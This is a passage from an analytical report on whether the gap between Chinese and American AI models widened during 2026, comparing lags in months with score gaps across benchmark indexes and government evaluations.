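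The timing fits this explanation, and so does the list of companies that later received permission. ETO, a research group that tracks new technologies, reported in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Beijing had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance while other firms waited. Lin and Yao worked for two of those three companies. In July, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), the government was planning to allow fewer than 200,000, for its largest AI companies. But the three companies were also among the biggest buyers of chips in China and would probably have been among the first to receive permission anyway. Semafor itself noted the day after the summit that Beijing was reportedly about to approve imports, so the speeches may have made no difference.

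The lobbying explanation is much weaker for Tang. He did not mention chips in his warning, and these reports did not name Zhipu among the companies that received permission. Zhipu was also on the American export blacklist, so approval from Beijing would not have been enough to let it buy from Nvidia. Tang did ask the government for help during the panel, but with research conditions rather than chips. Li made the most direct request for computing power, ending the discussion with a call for more GPUs for young researchers.

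The complaint could be true even where lobbying was part of the motive. Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German think tank MERICS, saw Beijing's decision to let its big technology companies buy H200s as evidence that they still needed Nvidia chips to keep pace.

Tang also had reasons to keep quiet, which gives his warning some credibility. Zhipu was newly listed and losing a lot of money, and its chairman had just presented it as a representative of the whole Chinese industry. Investors might have sold their shares if they thought that industry was falling further behind, and officials might have disliked hearing the warning from a company with state-backed investors.

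Tang's warning does not seem to have done Zhipu lasting harm. Its shares had risen 36 per cent in the two trading days before the summit, according to Business Today. Later in January, AFP reported that they had risen 80 per cent since the listing. The shares were still far above the offer price in April, although Fortune (2026) noted that they sometimes rose or fell by a tenth or more in a day. These gains suggest that the risk was smaller than it looked, though they do not show that investors agreed with Tang or even noticed the remark. His warning was about China as a whole, and an investor could have taken it as a reason to give Zhipu more money for research.

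Lin left Alibaba by early March. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) noted that his departure "followed" his January remarks but did not claim that they caused it. He was the third top executive to leave, so his departure may have had other causes and is poor evidence that candour was dangerous.

The keynote suggests a simpler motive, which is that Tang wanted to persuade researchers to take up a difficult research programme. Immediately after the warning, he asked what researchers should do next, and he spent much of the remaining talk answering. An audience convinced that China had already won would have had less reason to take up that work. The speech doesn't rule out a commercial motive as well, but this one explains why he raised the subject when he did.

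### The Decoder's coverage in spring 2026

The Decoder returned to the gap in May, after CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier and showed the gap growing. The headline of The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* attributed this conclusion to the agency, but the article disputed it. The article suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and contrasted its results with Artificial Analysis's index, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

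In both reports, The Decoder relayed a claim that the gap was widening and then gave a reason to doubt it. In January it referred only generally to open releases, but in May it printed a chart comparing American and Chinese models over time, which readers could check. It gave no comparable evidence for its suspicion of CAISI's motives. A government agency may well have an interest in finding its own country ahead, but that does not show that its tests were wrong.

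The Decoder also no longer suggested that Chinese models had caught up. It argued that they might succeed anyway, because many customers would accept a slightly weaker model at a much lower price. It did not mention Tang, but a constant gap would be consistent with his milder statement in January that the gap had not narrowed as people imagined.

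## What it means for the gap to widen

Tang compared China and the United States without saying what he was measuring. "The gap" could be the time by which Chinese models trail American ones, or the difference in the models' test scores, the models' usefulness, or the two countries' capacity for research. The gap can widen by one of these measures while narrowing by another in the same year.

### Months, points, usefulness and research capacity

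The lag is the time one side takes to reach a level of capability after the other has reached it. If an American model reaches some level in January and a Chinese model reaches it in August, the lag is seven months. The score gap is the difference between the two sides' best scores on the same test at the same date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker, gives both for June 2026. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had reached 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

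A lag can also be measured backwards or forwards, as scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. They differ when the two sides improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the follower is 8.2 points behind. The leader passed the follower's level seven months ago, but the follower will need almost ten months to reach the leader's. Published lags are usually backward-looking, because forward-looking lags require a forecast.

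Usefulness is how much work people can get done with a model. It depends on price, speed and reliability as well as capability, and it has no standard unit. Research capacity is the resources a country has to make its next models, including researchers, ideas and computing power. The gap in research capacity can widen while the gap between released models closes, because research capacity affects only later models.

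### Countries and kinds of release

Comparing China with the United States is different from comparing open-weight models with closed ones, but the two comparisons overlap so much that Epoch AI found similar gaps. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how bond yields move after model releases, warns that an apparent effect of openness could have another cause, because open models tend to be further from the frontier and Chinese developers are more likely to release models openly.

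Some American models are open, and some Chinese models are closed. OpenAI published the parameters of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max only through an API in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of models. The French company Mistral also publishes many of its models, which count in a comparison of open and closed models but not in one between China and the United States.

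These exceptions can change the result. Qwen3.7-Max, a closed Chinese model, scored 153.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while the best open-weight model at the time, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0, according to Epoch AI. China was therefore 2.6 points closer to the American frontier than open models. If Chinese companies kept more of their best models closed, open models could fall further behind while China caught up. An American company could also close the gap between open and closed models by releasing the weights of its best model, without improving any Chinese model.

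### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best models tend to approach the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and the test then no longer separates them. Anyone who wants to follow the gap for longer has to connect old tests with new ones. The ECI does this with 41 benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that one formula predicts the score of any model on any benchmark:

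score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

The researchers know only the scores, so a computer has to estimate the capabilities and difficulties. It starts them all at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible combinations. Models that were tested on several benchmarks make up for some of the missing scores by linking models that were tested on different ones. If models A and B were tested on an old benchmark, and B and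 C on a new one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as is the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score of 140 means nothing by itself, but a rise from 140 to 150 should be as large an improvement as one from 100 to 110. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half its attempts.

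Two countries with the same overall score could still be far apart in a particular field. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about four months behind in general capability but six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The index also leaves out price and speed, and it may overstate China's capability, since Epoch AI cites some evidence that the developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

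To calculate the lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the most recent date when the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024, so the lag at that point was 14 months. Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every day and averages the results to get its figure of seven months.

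### A constant lag and a growing score gap

The frontier has not always moved at the same speed. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose by about six points a year before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. If the lag stays the same, this acceleration makes the score gap larger:

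score gap = points gained per year × lag in years

In the example below, the follower's score always equals the leader's score seven months earlier. The leader has a score of 100 in month 0, when it speeds up from six points a year to 14. With a seven-month lag, the gap is 6 × 7/12 = 3.5 points at the old speed and 14 × 7/12 ≈ 8.2 points at the new one.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Lag |
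|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 3.5 points | 7 months |
| 3 | 103.5 | 98.0 | 5.5 points | 7 months |
| 7 | 108.2 | 100.0 | 8.2 points | 7 months |
| 12 | 114.0 | 105.8 | 8.2 points | 7 months |

The follower stays the same number of months behind the leader, but the difference between their scores more than doubles. Whether the gap has widened therefore depends on whether it is measured in months or in points.

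The larger score gap would also widen the difference in the length of tasks each side could handle. If every five points still doubled the time horizon, the leader could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's before the acceleration, and about three times as long after it.

But a constant lag does not make the score gap grow forever. In the example, the gap grows for seven months, until the follower speeds up too, and then stays at 8.2 points. It would keep growing only if the leader accelerated again or the lag lengthened.

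A follower's score gap can grow even as its time lag shrinks. If a follower cut its lag from seven months to five during the acceleration, the score gap would still rise from 3.5 points to 5.8. To keep the gap at 3.5 points, it would have to cut its lag to three months, and a comparison of scores would not show that progress.

The example is simplified, because Epoch AI's rates come from straight lines fitted to the scores of record-setting models, and the actual lag between China and the United States has varied. The calculation shows only that the two measures can disagree, so anyone who reports a widening gap should say which measure they used.

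### Why lags are hard to measure

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so capability rises in jumps. A new model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier one from the other country, so the lag depends on which earlier model an analyst chooses. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 when it came out in January 2025, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) and o1 (142.7, December 2024). R1's lag was a little over four months if measured from o1-mini and just over one month if measured from o1.

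An analyst can also draw a smooth trend line for each country and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the lag is growing. But a smooth line hides a sudden change, such as one unusually good model, until several more releases confirm it.

The jumps also affect a lag calculated day by day. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, then falls suddenly. On the ECI, China set no new record between DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026. The measured lag was therefore growing when Tang spoke on 10 January, but it would have grown even if Chinese companies were improving their next models very quickly.

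The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 159 to 165, which is nearly as wide as some of the gaps that people use the index to measure. Scores also change when new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about two points below OpenAI's o3 in the data behind the seven-month average, but only 0.6 points below it in the data from September 2026, which makes the two models equal under the one-point rule.

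Because of this uncertainty, analysts must decide how strong the evidence has to be before they say one model has matched another. For open models in early 2026, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months under a lenient rule that counts an open model as matching a closed one unless it is significantly worse. The lag rises to six months if the open model must score higher. The average score gap over the same period was eight points, which the frontier takes almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The six-month lag is therefore more consistent with the score gap.

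Tests also compress differences near their maximum and minimum scores. Suppose the leader's capability is always one unit higher than the follower's, and both take the same benchmark (with a slope of 1) as they improve:

| Stage | Follower's score | Leader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is too hard for both | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| The test suits both | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
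| The test is too easy for both | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

On this test alone, the gap would appear to widen and then almost disappear, although the difference in capability never changed. A Chinese model that comes within three points of an American one on an old benchmark may be no closer in capability than before. A sudden American lead on a very hard new benchmark is equally weak evidence that the gap has grown.

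Older tests were also narrower. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, four benchmarks defined the state of the art. SemiAnalysis describes them as simple multiple-choice questions, word problems and programming tasks limited to single functions. An open model could do well on them without being able to do a programmer's job.

The ECI reduces this problem by giving more weight to tests that still separate the models, but cannot eliminate it at the frontier. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them. The measured lag also depends on the index. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

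### How a score gap becomes a difference in usefulness

Yao Shunyu of Tencent explained at the January summit why a small difference in capability can matter to a business. He described someone who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks each day. In ChinaTalk's translation, a very good model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six. The user does not know in advance which tasks the weaker model will get right, so he or she has to spend extra effort monitoring it.

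Yao did not calculate how much time this takes the user, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose each of the ten tasks takes an hour by hand, and the user checks every result and redoes the failures. The strong model gets 8.5 tasks right on average, and the weaker one gets 5.5.

| Time to check each result | Time saved per day with the strong model | Time saved per day with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
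| None, because the user knows which will fail | 8.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 15 minutes | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

The strong model always saves three hours more than the weaker one, but checking uses up most of the time the weaker model saves. If each check takes half an hour, the strong model saves seven times as much time, although it completes only about one and a half times as many tasks. Yao said that many Americans were willing to pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one might cost $50 or $20. At $200,000 a year, an hour of work costs about $100, so the extra three hours would cover the better model's monthly price in a single day.

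The same arithmetic applies to a constant lag. Suppose each ECI point multiplies the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) by 1.2, and the follower succeeds on 5.5 tasks out of ten. A leader 3.5 points ahead would then complete about seven, and a leader 8.2 points ahead about 8.4. With half-hour checks, the follower's model saves half an hour a day, while the leader's saves two hours in the first case and 3.4 hours in the second. The factor of 1.2 is an assumption, and the real one varies from task to task. Where it is higher, a modest score gap makes an even larger difference.

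A higher score may make no practical difference on easy tasks. Yao said that ChatGPT might have become better at abstract mathematics over the past year, but most people could not feel the difference because they used it as an improved search engine. If two models can both answer someone's questions, the cheaper one may be the better choice. The difference in usefulness could therefore shrink for ordinary users while it grows for programmers. Yao expected the difference between strong and slightly weaker models to become increasingly pronounced for business customers.

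### Which gap Tang meant

Tang was answering people who were comparing how good Chinese and American models were at that moment, so his words fit the score gap best. This reading also makes it easy to reconcile his statements that the gap might be widening and that it had not narrowed as people imagined. Chinese companies could have stayed about the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grew.

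Tang was comparing countries, so the right test of his claim is to compare the best Chinese model with the best American one, whether or not their developers publish the parameters. If he also meant unreleased models, no public index can show whether he was right.

Tang may also have meant a gap in usefulness, since he complained about high benchmark scores that bring users no benefit. A gap in research capacity fits his remarks less well, because he raised that subject separately, on the panel.

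The least natural reading is that the lag is growing, meaning Chinese companies are taking longer to match each American advance. Tang gave no example of that.

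## What tests of released models show

A month before the summit, DeepSeek had made a claim very close to Tang's warning, with more specific reasons. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical paper for the model of that name, observed that open models were still improving but that closed ones had sped up at "a significantly steeper rate". The gap between them therefore "appears to be widening", especially on complex tasks. The paper compared rates of improvement, so it described a growing gap in scores, not necessarily a longer lag in time.

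### The evidence in January 2026

DeepSeek blamed three weaknesses in open models. Most used the standard Transformer design, which made long tasks slow and expensive. Their developers spent too little computing power on post-training, the later stage that trains a model to reason and use tools. As agents, the models were worse than closed ones at following instructions and handling unfamiliar situations.

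DeepSeek then explained how it had tackled these problems. For each new token, V3.2 selects 2,048 earlier ones to focus on instead of giving the whole text equal attention. DeepSeek used more than a tenth as much computing for post-training as for the initial training, and it built over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks.

According to the paper, V3.2 performed about as well as GPT-5, and a variant called V3.2-Speciale matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the world's best models. These claims are hard to reconcile with a widening gap, and a company launching a model has a motive to describe a serious problem that the model then solves. Independent scores supported the paper's description of the problem more than its claim to have solved it. Epoch AI gave V3.2 a score of 144.6 on the ECI, against 150 for GPT-5 and 154 for Gemini 3 Pro. In November, the American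 agency CAISI had similarly judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones.

The gap in ECI scores grew during 2025. In January, DeepSeek's R1 was three points behind OpenAI's o1. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.3, about two points below Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese developers then released several models that scored almost the same as Qwen3, while GPT-5 raised the top American score to 150 in August and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154 in November. By the time Tang spoke, the gap was nearly nine points.

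The lag is less certain. Under Epoch AI's one-point rule, a score of 145.3 matched the American frontier only until OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. This makes the lag almost nine months on 10 January 2026, the day of Tang's speech, which is longer than the average of seven but well inside the range of four to 14. Epoch AI's later data put V3.2 level with o3, which cuts the lag to between five and seven months, depending on whether V3.2 also counts as level with o3-pro, released in June 2025. The gap in points is still almost eight with the revised scores, so its growth during 2025 is much better established than any growth in the lag.

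On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, the gap shrank from nine points to three within about five weeks of Tang's warning, partly because of a new model from his own company, Zhipu. When Tang spoke, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, the best open model, scored 42. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 47 later that month. In February Zhipu released GLM-5, which scored 50, against 53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

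The ECI showed no such change. It put GLM-5 at 146.6, below Kimi K2.5 and almost nine points below Opus 4.6. Zhipu's new model scored about the same as o3, which was ten months old. The two indexes use different tests, and Artificial Analysis's had just ten, chosen for their relevance to paid work. A developer that concentrated on coding and agent tasks, as Zhipu did, could score much higher on such an index without improving as much at other tasks.

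### Four results from the spring

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. A few weeks later CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. At the end of May, Epoch AI published its comparison of open and closed models, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

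| Result | Models compared | Kind of test | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, March | Best American and best Chinese | Votes by users | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Public and non-public tasks | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis, 30 April | Best closed and best open-weight | A combined index | 6 points |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May | Best closed and best open-weight | A combined index | 4 months, 8 points |

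The AI Index figure came from Arena, a website where visitors type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. With ratings of around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, so users would prefer the American model in roughly 56 comparisons out of 100. The percentage is a poor measure of how far apart the models are, because Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every rating without changing any predictions, and the same lead would then be more than eight per cent.

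The votes show that ordinary users found the answers almost equally good. But people tend to ask questions that several models can answer well, and they judge style and clarity as much as correctness. Most users cannot tell which of two long proofs contains an error, and they do not have a model work on a large program for six hours. The result supports what Yao Shunyu said at the summit about people who use chatbots as an improved search engine, but it doesn't show that the best Chinese model could do the hardest work the best American one could.

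CAISI measured success on tasks with right and wrong answers. Its method resembles the ECI's, but it estimates the difficulty of each task instead of each benchmark. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed in more than nine attempts out of ten.

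CAISI's choice of tests explains much of this gap. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two with unpublished questions: ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set of abstract puzzles and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software in another programming language. It also built a cybersecurity test from existing challenges. The averages below are calculated from CAISI's results.

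| Tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six established public tests | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the cyber test | 76% | 56% | 41% |

The most informative comparison is with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which did about as well as DeepSeek's model on the public tests but was almost 16 points ahead on the other three. If DeepSeek's model had been weaker on those three only because the questions were harder, Opus 4.6 should have lost about as much ground. The difference may mean that DeepSeek trained its model with the public tests in mind, or that Opus 4.6 was better at long programming tasks and puzzles.

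CAISI is a government agency that might welcome an American lead, as The Decoder pointed out, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

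CAISI may still have overstated the lag of Chinese models as a group, because V4 Pro was the best Chinese model it had evaluated, but not necessarily the best available. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54, and V4 Pro scored 52. CAISI also wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" China's by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady lag in time, while its chart showed a growing gap in capability scores.

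Edwards and Emberson's figure is four months under their lenient rule and six under their stricter one, so the choice of rule explains half of the difference between four months and eight. Even six might be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

They compared open and closed models, not countries, but this made little difference in these months because the leading open models were Chinese. Their earlier analysis, in October 2025, had found a lag of three months. The new figure is weak evidence that the gap was widening, because the first average covers almost three years and the second just five months, and a single release can produce a one-month difference.

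A better test compares the start and end of the five months on the same edition of the index. On 10 January, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) led DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) by 7.7 points. In late May, GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) led Kimi K2.6 (151.6) by 7.8 points. Both sides had gained about five points, so the score gap that opened in 2025 had stopped growing but had not closed.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that did better against American competitors than any earlier GLM. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, called it the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. It also overtook Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest flagship, on the HTML leaderboard of Design Arena, which compares web designs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend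 patterns*, attributed this to its reliable use of familiar templates, a useful but narrow skill.

On Artificial Analysis's broader index, GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the best closed model, the same gap as in early January. It trailed by only about three months, but the leading American models had improved quickly in that time.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that China's shortfall fell from nine per cent in May to six per cent in June. It had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. Bloomberg Intelligence pointed to GLM-5.2's first place in agentic coding and to the two Chinese models in the global ranking of LiveBench, a public set of tests. These percentages depend heavily on how difficult the tests are.

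The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that GLM-5.2 performed most like Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Overall, AISI put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Few other measurements use the same approach for both years.

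The open models were further behind the frontier when AISI asked them to combine skills in a whole attack on a simulated company network than when it tested those skills separately. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to publish them later that month. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking of text answers, and its price was 40 per cent lower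 than Opus 4.8's.

The Decoder gave the front-end ratings as 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. If the ratings work like Arena's others, users would prefer its design to Fable 5's in about 57 per cent of comparisons. But the same article reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the expert-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. Both results were independent of Moonshot, and citing only one could make China seem either to have caught up or to be far behind.

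Moonshot's own results were more modest than some of the headlines. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 also ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Moonshot's results and independent ones therefore placed it above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best model two months earlier, but below its successor, Fable 5.

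This explains why some observers counted the lag in weeks. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. scaling01's estimate of under two months on Artificial Analysis's index supports him, but scaling01's estimate on the ECI was about five months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score holds, Kimi K3 continued the past rate of Chinese progress rather than speeding it up.

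The first government assessment covered only cybersecurity. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
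| Exploits that let an attacker run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but much worse than the best American models. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would refuse some of this work. The institutes' overall estimate for Kimi K3 was uncertain because it relied on a single benchmark. The Decoder noted that both countries' cyber scores had been rising since early 2025, with the Chinese models always behind.

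### Whether the scores flatter Chinese models

Clark suspected Moonshot of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for well-known tests in a way that harms its performance on other tasks. He found Kimi K3 brittle and thought that open models sometimes lacked closed models' ability to generalise. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, so his impression alone is weak evidence. But Epoch AI's finding about private benchmarks and CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro lend it some support. DeepSeek itself had conceded in the V3.2 paper that open agents generalised less well than closed ones, which made them less effective in real use.

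Tuning models for tests can also distort the trend in the gap. If Chinese developers had always overstated their models' ability by the same amount, the measured gap would be too small but would still grow or shrink at the right times. If they had tuned more aggressively in 2026 than in 2025, some of the apparent progress in the first half of 2026 would not be real. No test has yet directly measured whether this tuning increased.

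Defenders of the Chinese models could point to Arena, where Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding. Users vote there on responses to requests they write themselves, so a developer cannot train a model on the questions in advance. The result is good evidence against the view that the model was only good at exams, but weaker evidence against the claim that Chinese models fall behind on long and unfamiliar tasks, because a vote on how a web page looks does not test a model on long or unfamiliar work.

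AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not searched for the settings that suited them best. A company with a strong interest in the result would have spent more time on this. The underestimate would have to be large, though, to explain the difference between no successful exploits and 20.

Popularity was an unreliable guide to American models too. In November many users praised Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and some called it the best model in the world, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it sixth on their own very difficult test. They thought most of those praising it had never given it a problem hard enough to reveal the difference. They also found OpenAI's strongest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". Users may prefer a model for its manner, speed or the look of its designs, and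 a Chinese model that is better in these respects has an advantage with customers even if it is less capable.

Testers responded to the dispute by replacing tests that had become too easy or too familiar. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index. This was one point less than GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are about 28 and 63 times as large. Willison called the small model "truly astonishing". Alternatively, the index may no longer have distinguished well between models at that level. In September Artificial Analysis removed a science test that the best models had mastered, added more realistic tasks and gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming".

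### From October to December

*China narrowing AI gap with US*, published by the state newspaper China Daily on 9 October 2026, put the gap at around three per cent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, on which the best Chinese model scored 46 and the best American one 58, making the Chinese score 21 per cent lower. The models could not have changed enough in that time to explain the difference between the two figures, so most of it must have come from the tests.

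Version 5 has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Raschka publishes the scores for each category, which can vary widely for a single model. The French model Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 41 in knowledge work but only 13 in science. The new version also raised the share of the score that depends on non-public questions or answers from 45 to 60 per cent, and complex agent tasks now account for 55 per cent, according to a commentary that the Chinese business site Huxiu republished on 8 December, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models have all dropped out of the top ten: has the AI gap between China and the US widened again?", 2026).

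The models' scores differed widely on some of the new tasks. On a test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13 per cent, while most open models scored below 10 per cent. On realistic software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent and DeepSeek's model, the best of the open ones, scored 28 per cent. A year earlier, DeepSeek's own paper had found that open models were weakest on long, complex tasks like these.

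American companies then released new flagships in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 2 December, and it scored 42, ten points more than its predecessor. MiniMax released M4 a day later. It scored 47, the same as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and ranked twelfth, the highest of any Chinese model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made all of the top ten models.

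| Date in 2026 | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| Late January | GPT-5.2, 51 | Kimi K2.5, 47 | 4 |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | GLM-5, 50 | 3 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| June | Best closed model, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 27 October (version 5) | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 8 December (version 5) | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

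Huxiu's contrast between an 18-point gap in December and a four-point gap in January is misleading. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in between, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The four-point figure also applies only to the end of January, after Kimi K2.5 had come out, and the gap was nine points when Tang spoke.

The last two rows can be compared fairly because they use the same version of the index. In six weeks, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, so the gap grew by half. This is the strongest evidence from any public index that the gap widened during 2026. However, the period was short, three American companies happened to release new models during it, and a single Chinese release can also raise scores substantially, as GLM-5.4's ten-point improvement shows. But two of the leading Chinese companies had also just released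 new models, so the timing of releases does not fully explain the wider gap.

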